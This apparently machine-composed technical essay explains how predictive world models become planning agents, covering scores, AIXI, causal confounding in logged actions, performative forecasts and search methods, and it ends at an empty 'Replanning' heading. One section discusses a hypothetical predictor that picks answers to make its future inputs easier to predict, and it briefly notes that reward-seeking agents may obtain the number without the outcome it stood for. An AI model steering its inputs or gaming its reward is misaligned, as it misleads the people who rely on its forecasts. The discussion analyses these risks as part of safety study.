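# Turning predictive world models into planning agents

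## What a predictive model lacks as a decision-maker

A world model is a learned model that predicts future observations, or representations of them, from past ones and, in some cases, from actions. Control engineers have planned with models of physical systems for decades, but the present use of the term goes back to a system that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built in 2018. In that system, one network compressed each image into a few numbers, another predicted how those numbers would change, and a small linear controller chose the actions (Wang, Deng and colleagues, *From Generation to Simulation*, 2026). Without the controller, the system could still have forecast its environment, but it would have had no way to choose actions.

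Many newer predictors come without a controller, so anyone who wants an agent has to build the rest of it around the predictor. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that video is abundant, but recordings that also include the actions behind it are expensive to collect. Researchers therefore train on observations alone where they can.

### Two opposite goals, one model

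Take a living room with a camera in it, a wall thermometer in view of the camera, and an electric heater that somebody can switch on or off each hour. The observation *o* is the photograph. An encoder *f* turns the photograph into a latent state *z* = *f*(*o*), the list of numbers by which the model represents the situation internally. A predictor *p* takes the latent state and an action *a* (heater on, heater off) and computes the next latent state, *z′* = *p*(*z*, *a*). The training data consist of photographs, heater settings and the photographs *o′* taken an hour later, and training adjusts *f* and *p* to make the average of

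$$\lVert\, p(f(o), a) - f(o') \,\rVert^2$$

small. Some models predict the next image itself, or a probability distribution over next states in place of a single one. The argument below is the same for them.

An encoder can satisfy this objective uselessly by returning the same numbers for every photograph. The predictor is then always right, but the latent state contains no information. Zhu uses this case to show that accurate latent prediction does not guarantee a useful representation, and adds that an encoder may, less severely, keep what is easy to predict (the wallpaper) and drop what a decision depends on (the thermometer). Practical systems therefore add to the objective. Some also reconstruct the image from the latent state, while the recent LeWorldModel pushes its latent states towards a spread-out Gaussian distribution so that they cannot all be the same.

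Suppose the trained model correctly predicts that an hour of heating warms a room by two degrees and an hour without heating cools it by one. A plan is a sequence of actions considered before any of them is executed, and a rollout is the sequence of states the model predicts when it is given a plan's actions one after another. If the room starts at 16 degrees, there are four two-hour plans to compare. Heating for both hours ends at 20 degrees, heating for either one of the hours ends at 17, and leaving the heater off ends at 14.

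These forecasts alone give no reason to turn the heater on or off. A tenant who wants to sit in the room will run the heater for both hours, while one who wants to store wine there will leave it off, even if both use the same model. A more accurate model would help both tenants but would still give no reason to prefer one goal over the other.

This holds only if the latent state retains what each tenant cares about. Zhu calls a representation *control sufficient* if an agent using only that representation can earn as much reward as an agent with the full history of observations and actions. Sufficiency therefore depends on the goal. An encoder that keeps the temperature and discards the daylight is sufficient for both tenants, but not for a third who wants to stop the curtains from fading.

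### The general construction

To get from forecasts to behaviour, someone has to rank the rollouts. Write *S* for the score, the number by which the agent ranks plans, and *H* for the horizon, the number of steps ahead that it rolls each plan out. The agent looks for

$$\arg\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} S(\hat z_1,\dots,\hat z_H), \qquad \hat z_0 = f(o), \quad \hat z_{k+1} = p(\hat z_k, a_k).$$

The agent encodes the present observation, rolls out candidate plans, and chooses the plan whose predicted states have the highest score. For goal-reaching tasks, Zhu instead minimizes a cost (a score with the sign reversed), defined as the distance between the last predicted state and the latent state of the goal. If the predictor is stochastic, the agent ranks plans by expected score or cost.

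The agent then usually executes only the first action, takes a new observation and searches again. Engineers call this replanning, or model-predictive control. If the model predicted that an hour of heating would bring the room to 18 degrees, but somebody opens a window and it only reaches 17, the next search starts from 17.

A bare predictor thus needs an action input, a search, a score and a loop of observation and replanning. According to Zhu, a model trained only on observations implicitly averages over whatever behaviour produced them. If the household always turns the heater on at seven, the model correctly forecasts a warm room at eight, but it has no separate forecast for a morning when the heater stays off. Training it on recordings that include the heater setting supplies the missing action input, and the task is still prediction. The search is a general-purpose procedure that does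 not depend on facts about rooms or heaters, and the loop needs a sensor and a clock.

Prediction alone cannot establish that 20 degrees is better than 14, so a person has to define the score by writing a formula, choosing a goal photograph or rating outcomes. A predictive model can provide latent states and distances between them for use in the score, and it can learn to forecast a reward signal if the data include one. Zhu assumes the reward function is given and notes in a footnote that designing one is an engineering problem in its own right, since a robot's reward may have to combine success, speed, energy use and safety.

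Some scores come from prediction itself, but a designer still has to pick which one the agent uses. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) reviews several. An agent can seek information gain, meaning the observations that most improve its model. It can also seek empowerment, which is control over its environment, or minimise free energy, which favours highly predictable states. With any of these in place of *S*, a planner would act without a task from outside. In the living room, an agent seeking information gain might flip the heater on and off until it had nothing left to learn about it, and either tenant would get the room they wanted only by luck.

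### AIXI: perfect prediction, exhaustive search and a reward

AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, is the standard way to examine whether a good enough predictor could settle what to do despite the missing score. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) builds this agent in stages. In each cycle *k*, the agent outputs an action *a<sub>k</sub>*, and the environment returns an input consisting of an observation *o<sub>k</sub>* and a numerical reward *r<sub>k</sub>*. The agent's task is to maximise the sum of rewards up to a final cycle *m*. If the environment were a known deterministic program, and the possible actions and inputs were finite in number, the agent could try every possible behaviour against it and keep the best. Hutter considers this unremarkable because assuming a known environment removes the difficulty.

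For unknown environments he borrows Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which predicts a sequence by averaging over all the programs that could have produced it, with more weight on shorter programs. The division of labour is the one that concerns us here. As Hutter, in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, puts it, decision theory suits active agents in known environments, and Solomonoff's induction suits passive prediction of unknown ones. AIXI joins the two:

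$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \,\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that might be the environment, *U* is a universal computer that runs it, and *ℓ*(*q*) is its length in bits. The last sum includes every program that, given the actions, outputs exactly the past observations and rewards and the future ones under consideration. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The square bracket is the score. The alternating maxima and sums to its left are a search over every possible future up to cycle *m*, averaging over the environment's possible responses and maximising over the agent's possible actions. AIXI's later actions can depend on what it will have observed by then, whereas the planner in the previous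 section commits to a fixed sequence.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that it maximises expected total reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). This guarantee is limited because the weights depend on the choice of universal prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites results showing that, under some priors, AIXI never converges to acting optimally in its actual environment. No computer can run AIXI, and Hutter's bounded variant, which competes with all agents of program length *l* and computation time *t*, takes time of the order of *t* · 2<sup>*l*</sup>.

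What matters more is the square bracket. To Solomonoff's predictor, the reward is one more part of the input to forecast, with no special standing. It becomes the goal only because Hutter's definition adds it up and maximises it, and he is candid about the reason: humans will eventually be the agent's environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Other contents would fit the same slot. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI to an agent that maximises any continuous utility function, with the external reward as only one option. So the best predictor that theory can define, with unlimited search on top, still waits for somebody to fill in the score. (A reward that arrives as an observation also brings a problem of its own, since an agent may find ways to obtain the number without the thing it stood for.)

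### Models that have already learned from reward

Two of the best-known agents with learned world models, MuZero and Dreamer, learn to predict reward while they learn the world model, so neither starts from a bare predictor. MuZero, Google DeepMind's program for board games and Atari games, combines learned latent dynamics with a tree search. It trains the dynamics to predict rewards, the value of a position (the reward it can expect from there on) and the moves that the search prefers, and it never has to predict an image. The Dreamer systems do reconstruct images, but they also learn to predict reward, and then train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, inside the model's own rollouts. Wang and colleagues credit the third version of Dreamer with stable training in more than 150 environments without manual tuning.

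These results are impressive, but they come from models that had a reward to learn from, and they provide much less evidence about whether a score added afterwards to a reward-free model will work. The practical difference appears when the goal changes. A MuZero-style model of the living room, trained on a reward for warmth, does not need to represent daylight, and a new tenant with different wishes would have to supply new rewards and train it again. With a model trained only to predict, the tenant can replace *S* and search again, but only if the encoder happened to keep the relevant details, which no reward signal steered it to do.

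An agent can even do without a model of its surroundings. AIQI, the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), applies induction directly to the return, which is the reward accumulated over the next *H* steps, rounded down to one of *M* levels. It therefore produces no forecast of its surroundings that could be ranked by another score.

### From a capable agent back to a model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, competent agents have an implicit world model even if they don't use an explicit one. The paper compares this result with two older problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a world model and a policy. The theorem shows that the world model can be recovered from a policy and its goals.

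The environment in the theorem has finitely many states and at least two actions, the agent can get from any state to any other, the transition probabilities do not change over time, and the agent observes the state in full. The agent is a deterministic policy that receives a goal along with the history so far. Goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach this state, then at the next step be in that one", or a choice between several such sequences, and the depth *n* is the length of the longest sequence. The competence assumption is that for every goal up to depth *n* the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best achievable. Then anyone who can query the policy can compute an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability *P* with

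$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.7 and an agent with *δ* = 0.1, goals of depth 51 bring the error below about 0.10. Getting it below 0.01 takes a depth of about 5,000.

The proof uses only the agent's choices between bets, so it doesn't require looking inside the agent. Suppose switching the heater on at 16 degrees leads to 18 degrees with an unknown probability, because people sometimes open the window. The agent can choose one of two goals. The first is to press button A now and then reach 18 degrees at most *k* times in the next 50 such attempts. The second is to press button B now and then reach it more than *k* times in those attempts. A competent agent presses the button for the likelier outcome, which is B when *k* is small and A when *k* is large. If it switches near *k* = 35, the unknown probability is near 35/50, or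 0.7.

Richens and colleagues tried a version of the procedure on agents that broke the competence assumption. They trained the agents on random experience in an artificial environment of 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely on some goals. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The environment was very small, but the result suggests that the worst-case competence assumption is stricter than the method needs. The method does need agents that can handle goals deeper than a single step. A second theorem shows that an agent can be optimal for all goals that end with its next step and still have a policy that reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

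The theorem shows that general agents contain world models, but it doesn't help derive an agent from a world model. Its agents are given their goals, so it provides no reason to expect a good predictor to develop goals or begin to act. Richens and colleagues also state explicitly that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. An earlier version of the paper was titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the result more accurately than "need".

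Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to agents that see only part of the state, provided *δ* is below one half. He notes that the goals still refer to the underlying states, so, oddly, an agent can achieve one without any observation that shows it has done so. If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. He also warns that the partially observed result might not hold if delay is penalised, because his proof relies on goals for which wandering at random, for as long as it takes, is an optimal strategy.

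## Predicting the effects of chosen actions

Adding the action input that a bare predictor lacks is a small engineering task. Engineers can append the action's numbers to the latent state or use them to rescale the network's internal activations. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng et al., 2026) instead feeds in rendered pictures of the robot's planned movements. Most of the difficulty is in finding data from which the predictor can learn what each action does.

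### From internet video to a robot arm

V-JEPA 2-AC, Meta's planning model for robot arms, needed few recordings of actions. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder and a predictor together on more than a million hours of internet video, without any action data. They hid patches of each clip and trained the networks to predict the latent representation of the hidden patches from the visible ones. The largest encoder has about a billion parameters.

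The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a dataset of people remotely operating a Franka robot arm. The clips last four seconds, at four frames a second. Each frame comes with seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. The action *a<sub>k</sub>* is the change in these numbers between frame *k* and the next. The researchers used no rewards or task labels and kept both failed and successful attempts.

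Write *f* for the frozen encoder, *p* for the new predictor and *s<sub>k</sub>* for the seven numbers at frame *k*. The main part of the training objective is to make

$$\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\big\lVert\, p\big((a_t, s_t, f(o_t))_{t\le k}\big) - f(o_{k+1}) \,\big\rVert_1$$

small, where the double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences. A second term runs the predictor for two steps on its own output, which reduces the build-up of errors in a rollout.

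A person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner chooses actions that minimise the distance to the photograph's latent state, and replans after every movement. Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid. They compared it with Octo, a model that copies demonstrated actions instead of planning. Octo's developers had pretrained it on more than a million robot trajectories, and Assran and colleagues fine-tuned it on Droid.

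| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each figure is an average over ten trials in each of the two laboratories, so small differences mean little. Picking up and placing the cup went better than grasping it, probably partly by chance and partly because of the extra pictures described below. The researchers also adapted Cosmos, a video-generation model, to the same robot data. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds even though it considered ten times as many candidates per round of search. In the one laboratory where they compared the two models, Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task.

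For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave the planner a photograph of the final goal and two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination. The planner worked towards the first picture for four steps, the second for ten and the final goal for four, on a fixed schedule. A person had therefore divided the task into stages, and Assran and colleagues say that without these sub-goals the model would have to plan over longer horizons. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm's axes point. V-JEPA 2-AC shows that a model trained mostly on passive video can learn to predict the effects of actions with little extra training, at least well enough to plan short movements on a table.

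### Inferring actions from unlabelled video

Collecting even 62 hours of robot data requires a robot and somebody to operate it. A model can instead infer the actions from video. Wang and colleagues cite Genie, a Google DeepMind system that learned actions from unlabelled internet videos and generated two-dimensional game worlds that people could play.

Models of this kind usually train two networks together. The first takes two consecutive frames and produces a short code, such as one of eight symbols. The second takes the earlier frame and the code and predicts the later frame. A code this short cannot describe a whole image, so training favours codes that carry information the second network could not have inferred from the earlier frame. In a platform game, this is mostly which way the player moved the character. After training, a person or a planner can choose the code in place of the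 first network.

The weakness is that the first network computes the code from the outcome. If such a model were trained on videos of living rooms with thermometers in view, one code might come to represent "the room got warmer", whether a heater or the afternoon sun warmed it. A planner could select that code and predict a warm room, even if the warming depended on the sun, which the agent can't control.

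To connect inferred codes to real controls, someone has to record a machine's commands alongside its video, at least for a while, and learn which command produces which code. This mapping must also hold in new scenes and on other machines, and the codes must exclude changes that no control can cause. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that when models are trained on human video, the effect of a chosen action is generally not identifiable from the data, even if the experimenter can reset the environment, because the step from video to action is itself learned and makes errors. Wang and colleagues, whose survey covers 200 works up to June 2026, still list a unified action interface as a direction for future research.

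### Seeing an action and choosing it

Recorded actions can mislead a planner too. Suppose a child stands behind a parked van on 20% of trips down a certain road. Drivers can see the child, but the car's camera, mounted lower, cannot. Drivers always brake when the child is there and never otherwise. When the child is there, the collision rate is 30% if the driver brakes and would be 90% if the driver did not. When there is no child, the rate is 1% either way.

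A world model trained on the camera's recordings will learn that a collision follows 30% of the times the car brakes and 1% of the times it doesn't. A planner that uses these numbers to avoid collisions will never brake. The numbers still describe the log correctly, and a passenger who feels the car brake is right to expect danger.

The notation for the difference comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *P*(outcome | *a*) is the probability of the outcome among cases in which somebody is seen to do *a*. *P*(outcome | do(*a*)) is the probability if somebody sets the action to *a* from outside, whatever would normally have led to it. With *h* for whether the hazard is present,

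$$P(\text{collision}\mid a)=\sum_h P(\text{collision}\mid a,h)\,P(h\mid a),$$

$$P(\text{collision}\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_h P(\text{collision}\mid a,h)\,P(h).$$

The formulas differ only in the last factor. In the log, drivers brake only when the child is there, so *P*(*h* | brake) is 1. A planner that cannot see the child chooses whether to brake for its own reasons, so its choice leaves the probability that the child is there at 0.2. Braking leads to a collision with probability 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 6.8%, and not braking with probability 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 18.8%. More recordings of the same drivers would only confirm the logged collision rates of 30% and 1%. A sequence model makes the same mistake when it generates its own actions and then treats them as evidence about its situation.

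Randomising the actions removes the error. If a coin flip determined whether to brake, the child would be there on 20% of trips in both groups, and the logged rates would be 6.8% and 18.8%. Nobody would run this experiment on a public road, but actions can be randomised in a simulator or on a slow robot arm.

Recording the hidden cause can also work. An analyst who knows when the child was there can compute a separate collision rate for each combination of child and action, then average the rates for each action with weights of 20% and 80%. The log above lacks the data for this, because drivers braked only when the child was there, and always did so. Suppose instead that drivers brake on 90% of the trips with the child and on 5% of the others. In the raw log, collisions then follow 24.7% of braking and 3.3% of not braking, which would still mislead a planner. If the log also records the child,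 all four rates are available, and the weighted averages are 6.8% for braking and 18.8% for not braking.

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) states that, in general, interpreting a learned *P*(outcome | history, *a*) as the effect of choosing *a* requires enough examples of each action and a valid causal argument. According to *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, the log in fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robot setups contains all the information that was available to the controller, so this conditional probability equals the probability of the outcome when *a* is chosen.

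That may help explain why V-JEPA 2-AC could plan without randomised data. It is an imperfect example, however, because its "actions" are the movements that took place rather than the operator's commands. If the gripper hits the table and stops, the data contain a short action, whatever the operator intended.

### Tests in learned world models

A planner can't use a model that ignores its action input, so a natural first test is whether the model's predictions depend on the action. In 2025 Assran and colleagues used a model to score many possible movements for one reaching task. The correct movement was about 10 centimetres, and the movement the model scored best was about 5 centimetres in the same direction. The model had learned roughly what the action does, and replanning can correct the remaining error.

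In *Does the Action Matter?*, Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo (2026) swapped the actions given to trained driving models. The models predict which pixels will show road, cars, pedestrians and other classes about half a second ahead. They are scored out of 100 on the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. On Cityscapes, a dataset of urban driving, a model without an action input scored 57.0. Supplying the car's real speed and rate of turn raised this by at most 2.5 points, but supplying an action from a different drive lowered the score by up to 23.2 points.

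The swap shows that the models depend heavily on the action, even though the gain in accuracy is small. The gain is small because, on ordinary logs, the past few frames already reveal most of what the driver will do next. But a model can pass the swap test and still depend on the action in the wrong way. The model in the braking example would pass easily, since its forecast jumps from 1% to 30% when the action changes.

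Other failures occur because the training data lacks some combinations of situation and action. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained models on expert recordings of tasks such as Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. An expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so a model can fit the data by predicting the expert's usual behaviour and giving little weight to the supplied action. Changing the action while holding the state fixed changed the predictions less in regions where the experts' goals had constrained their behaviour.

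They then gave the models new goals that combined familiar positions and movements in unfamiliar ways, such as avoiding the block. Planning with image-based models often got worse. To test whether vision was the cause, they trained more predictors on the objects' true positions. These predicted movement through free space well, but their errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000 when the new task involved contact with an object, so better vision alone would not fix the problem.

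*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) comes closest to the braking example in practice. Driving datasets contain almost no collisions because they come from ordinary traffic, where drivers resolve most conflicts in time. The researchers gave two existing models, Vista and GEM, dashcam images from the two seconds before real crashes. The models often generated futures without a crash. A planner using such forecasts would rate a dangerous path as highly as a cautious one.

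The remedy was to train a new model on ordinary driving and 6,194 clips of real crashes. It predicted collisions more faithfully, and on 200 scenes in which only one of two proposed paths succeeded, it picked the better path more reliably than Vista did. The crash clips supply missing outcomes, but the actions in them were not randomised. Crashes also make up about 40% of the distinct training clips, far more than their share of real driving, so the model's output can't be read as a crash probability. The researchers report a relatively low rate of false alarms on uneventful drives.

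In a simulator, researchers can intervene directly. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, save a simulator's complete state, run it forward with an action, then restore the state and run it again with a reference action, usually doing nothing. The random noise is the same both times, so any difference between the two futures is the effect of the action. Besides the usual prediction error, their training objective includes

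$$\big\lVert (\hat z^{\,a}-\hat z^{\,\varnothing})-(z^{a}-z^{\varnothing})\big\rVert^2,$$

where *z<sup>a</sup>* and *z*<sup>∅</sup> are the latent states after the action and the reference action, and the hats mark predictions.

Resani and Shi compared this paired training with a control that saw the same pairs of futures as separate examples. On Push-T, the added term reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4%. In a simulated task with a robot finger, it reduced the error by about 20% when the physics changed, but models trained from scratch this way were more than 50% worse at ordinary prediction. Adding the term only after normal training avoided this loss of accuracy. When the researchers added paired training to an existing planner, its success rate changed by no more than three percentage points, so better predictions of effects have not yet led to better decisions. The method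 also requires a simulator because it must return to exactly the same state, which is impossible on a real road or in a real kitchen.

The same problem can occur among language-model agents working as connected modules. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) argues that when hidden factors influence both the choice of action and what happens downstream, a predictor that forecasts accurately can still be wrong about the effects of interventions and pass its error from module to module.

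Even perfectly randomised data show only the average effect of braking, a drop in the collision rate from 18.8% to 6.8%, and not its effect on any particular trip. Braking might prevent collisions on 12% of trips and cause none, or it might prevent them on 18.8% and cause rear-end collisions on another 6.8%. Both cases give the same averages, and *WhatIf* (2026) proves the general result that randomised data cannot distinguish them.

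A planner choosing an action in advance can work with average outcomes, but finding out what would have worked in a failed attempt also requires using what happened in that attempt. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a boat that misses its mooring in an unknown current. The boat's drift reveals the current, which would also have acted on any other heading. A model that used the observed outcome found a successful command in 35–69% of events, compared with 9–25% for an ordinary predictor. A planner with the true simulator and the full starting state, but no knowledge of the outcome, found one in 14–23%.

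### Predictions that change what they predict

Data about chosen actions describe how people behaved when the data were collected. If pedestrians learn that automated cars always brake, more of them may step into the road. If the hazard were then present on 40% of trips, braking would lead to collisions on 12.6% of trips. The figure of 6.8% would be out of date because cars acting on it had changed how pedestrians behave.

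A published forecast can have this effect without a planner. Suppose a bridge jams on 90% of evenings when drivers hear no forecast, and that an announced jam probability *p* lowers the real probability to

$$g(p) = 0.9 - 0.8p,$$

because some drivers take another route. A model trained on the old data announces 90%, and the real figure drops to 18%. Retrained on the new data it announces 18%, and jams return on about 76% of evenings. Further rounds of retraining slowly approach 50%, the only announcement that comes true. Machine-learning researchers call such forecasts performative, and mathematicians call a value with *g*(*p*) = *p* a fixed point. If drivers reacted more strongly, with a slope steeper than −1, each round would overshoot by more than the last.

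Retraining can make the forecast accurate, but only if people's reactions to it are mild enough, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer a good outcome to a bad one. For example, a forecast of a bank run may have two fixed points, one where few customers expect a run and few withdraw their money, and one where everybody expects a run and the bank fails. A predictor would be accurate at either.

More worryingly, a predictor might come to favour answers that make its later inputs easier to predict. The 2019 post *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* describes a hypothetical system that is asked to name a promising material for solar cells and then trained on articles about whichever material it names. If articles about pyrite are confusing and articles about hematite are clear, the system might answer "hematite" because the articles that follow would be easier to predict.

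One commenter objected that nothing would lead a coherent probability model to do this. Sampling from its distribution produces "pyrite" with the probability the model assigns to that word, however confusing the articles that follow. Ordinary gradient training also adjusts each prediction towards the observed outcome and does not reward making later inputs easier to predict. Such a system should drift towards some fixed point without searching for the most predictable one. The post's author accepted much of this but still worried about systems that search for plausible stories using rough heuristics. The objection is convincing for standard next-word training, but it would not cover a system trained to maximise its total accuracy over a long interaction, since steering its future inputs would raise that total.

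The post proposes that developers fix all the training data in advance, clear the system's short-term memory between an answer and the material it leads to, or train the system in isolation and only afterwards use it to answer questions. These precautions stop the system from learning about its influence by trial and error, but they are less effective against a system that works out from general knowledge that people read its answers. Another option is to treat the announcement as an action, give the predictor an input for it, and collect data on how people respond to different announcements. Someone then has to specify which responses are desirable, and using that to score announcements turns the forecaster into a planner.

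### Leaving the planner out of the model

In Hutter's definition of AIXI, the agent's computation runs outside every program that might be its environment. None of these programs could contain AIXI, because the candidate environments are computable and AIXI is not.

This separation keeps AIXI from making the braking error. Its formula feeds actions into each candidate environment from outside, as do(*a*) requires, on the assumption that nothing in the environment influences both the agent's choice and the outcome. A real planner runs on a computer in a room. If a heatwave slows the computer and warms the room, the planner's choices and their apparent results again have a common cause.

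A model that leaves out the planner can also miss how a plan affects the planner. Suppose the living-room heater shares a fuse with the computer that controls it, and switching on the heater at full power trips the fuse. The rollout for "heat now, switch off in an hour" ends at the right temperature because the model treats the computer as still running when the second step is due. AIXI's formula has the same gap, since it computes a maximising action for every cycle up to the last and has no term for the possibility that the agent stops computing.

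Theorists have proposed treating the agent as part of the world it predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, so they are uncertain about themselves in the same way as about everything else. This also lets an agent reason about other agents that run a similar algorithm and are predicting it. Another proposal is the reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. It answers at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Both proposals are mathematical constructions and don't explain how to build a robot.

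Some precautions against manipulative predictions would remove knowledge that a planner running on a fuse needs. The 2019 post, for example, suggests keeping a model from knowing that it is an information-processing system in the world, so that it cannot reason about its own influence, although the author had found no way to make the idea precise.

Engineers can handle the simpler cases without a general theory. They can add the computer's power supply to the predicted state, include past outages in the training data, and consider whether a plan would disable the controller when scoring it. They can also account for planning time. V-JEPA 2-AC computes for 16 seconds before each movement, but its predictor has no input for that delay. This omission is harmless on a tabletop where nothing moves until the arm does, but in traffic the situation would have changed before the first action began.

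## Searching for a plan

The living-room heater had only four possible two-hour plans, so a planner could roll out all of them and keep the best. A plan for a whole day has 2<sup>24</sup> possibilities, nearly 17 million, and the seven numbers that move a robot arm can take any value within a range. In such cases a planner can try only a small share of the plans, and search methods differ mainly in how they choose which ones to try next. Most of the planners below score a plan by the distance between the last predicted latent state and the latent state of a goal photograph, with shorter distances scoring better.

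### Random sampling and the cross-entropy method

The simplest method draws plans at random, rolls each one out and picks the best. It only needs the model to return a prediction for any action, so it works with both discrete and continuous actions. It stops working as plans get longer. If one action in ten is acceptable at each step, then one in ten random one-step plans is acceptable, but only one in 100,000 five-step plans is. Random sampling is therefore mostly useful for short plans with few choices, or as a baseline for a more elaborate search.

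The cross-entropy method (CEM) uses each batch of samples to decide where to sample next. It keeps a Gaussian distribution for every number in the plan. In each round it samples plans, rolls them out, keeps the best few, and resets each Gaussian's mean and spread to match them.

A round is easy to work by hand if the latent state is a single number and the model is *z′* = *z* + *a*. In this example, the state starts at 0, the goal is 3, and the cost is the squared distance from the goal after two actions. The first round samples four plans and keeps two.

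| Plan | Final state | Cost | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 4 | no |
| (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.25 | yes |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 16 | no |
| (1.5, 2) | 3.5 | 0.25 | yes |

The mean of the two kept plans is (1.75, 1.25). It ends exactly at the goal of 3, so its cost is 0, although none of the sampled plans reached the goal. The first actions of the kept plans are each 0.25 from their mean, and the second actions are each 0.75 from theirs, so the next round will search a narrower range for the first action than for the second.

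The perfect result is partly luck, because one kept plan fell short by half a unit, the other overshot by the same amount, and the effects of actions in this world add up. With an obstacle in the way, averaging a plan that passes it on the left with one that passes it on the right might produce a plan that hits it. Real planners still return the mean. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) describe the planner released with two latent world models, LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, which predicts the features of a pretrained image network. The planner samples 300 plans per round, keeps the best 30 and runs 30 rounds. Each plan consists of five blocks of five actions, and the predictor advances one block at a time. One search therefore evaluates 9,000 plans and applies the predictor 45,000 times to choose 25 actions.

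CEM needs no more from the model than random sampling does, and it is the usual choice for continuous actions. The spread can shrink before the search has found a good region, so some planners move it only part of the way towards its new value in each round. Extra rounds improve the predicted result but not always the real one, because the search can also find plans whose results the model mispredicts.

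### Weighted averages, gradients and trees

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples plans, usually by adding noise to a current plan, but it doesn't divide them into kept and discarded. It averages all of them, giving plan *i* with cost *C<sub>i</sub>* the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-C_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-C_j/\lambda}}.$$

With *λ* = 1, the two good plans in the table get about 49% of the weight each, the plan with a cost of 4 gets 1%, and the plan with a cost of 16 gets almost nothing. The weighted average is about (1.74, 1.24), which ends at 2.98. With *λ* = 10, the poor plans get much more weight and the average ends at only 2.24. With *λ* close to zero, the plan with the lowest cost gets nearly all the weight. MPPI has the same requirements for the model as CEM and changes the plan more smoothly from round to round. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*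 (2026) uses MPPI for mazes, where a single plan can be up to 250 steps long.

Gradient descent changes a plan directly instead of sampling around it. The planner computes how the cost would change if each action changed slightly, then moves every action in the direction that lowers the cost. In the example above, the cost is (*a*<sub>0</sub> + *a*<sub>1</sub> − 3)<sup>2</sup>, and its derivative with respect to either action is 2(*a*<sub>0</sub> + *a*<sub>1</sub> − 3). For the plan (1, 0), this is −4. Subtracting 0.1 times the derivative from each action gives (1.4, 0.4) and lowers the cost from 4 to 1.44, and another step lowers it to 0.52.

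Gradient-based planning requires actions that can change by small amounts, and a predictor and cost function that the planner can differentiate, which neural networks provide. One forward and backward pass through the rollout improves all the actions at once, so the method suits long plans with many variables. It fails where the cost function is flat or where the nearest local minimum is not the goal, so planners usually start from several random plans. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, plan this way in a simulated maze. In one of their models, the distance to the goal in the most detailed latent space hardly changes until the robot is close, so the gradient gives almost no direction when the robot is far away.

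Tree search suits discrete actions, such as moves in a board game. Plans that begin with the same moves share the predictions for those moves, so the planner stores the predicted states in a tree and computes each one only once. The common variant, Monte Carlo tree search, grows the tree one state at a time. It picks moves by their average score so far, plus a bonus for moves it has seldom tried, until it reaches a state it has not predicted before. It then adds that state, estimates how good it is, and updates the average scores of the moves that led there.

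A tree search rarely reaches the end of a game, so it needs to estimate the value of the states where it stops. It also helps to predict which moves are worth exploring. MuZero learns to do both because it trains on rewards. A model trained without rewards does neither, so someone would have to supply a substitute, such as the distance to a goal state. A robot arm also has too many possible moves for the search to branch on each one, which is another reason the latent planners in this section sample actions or optimize them with gradients instead.

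### Replanning

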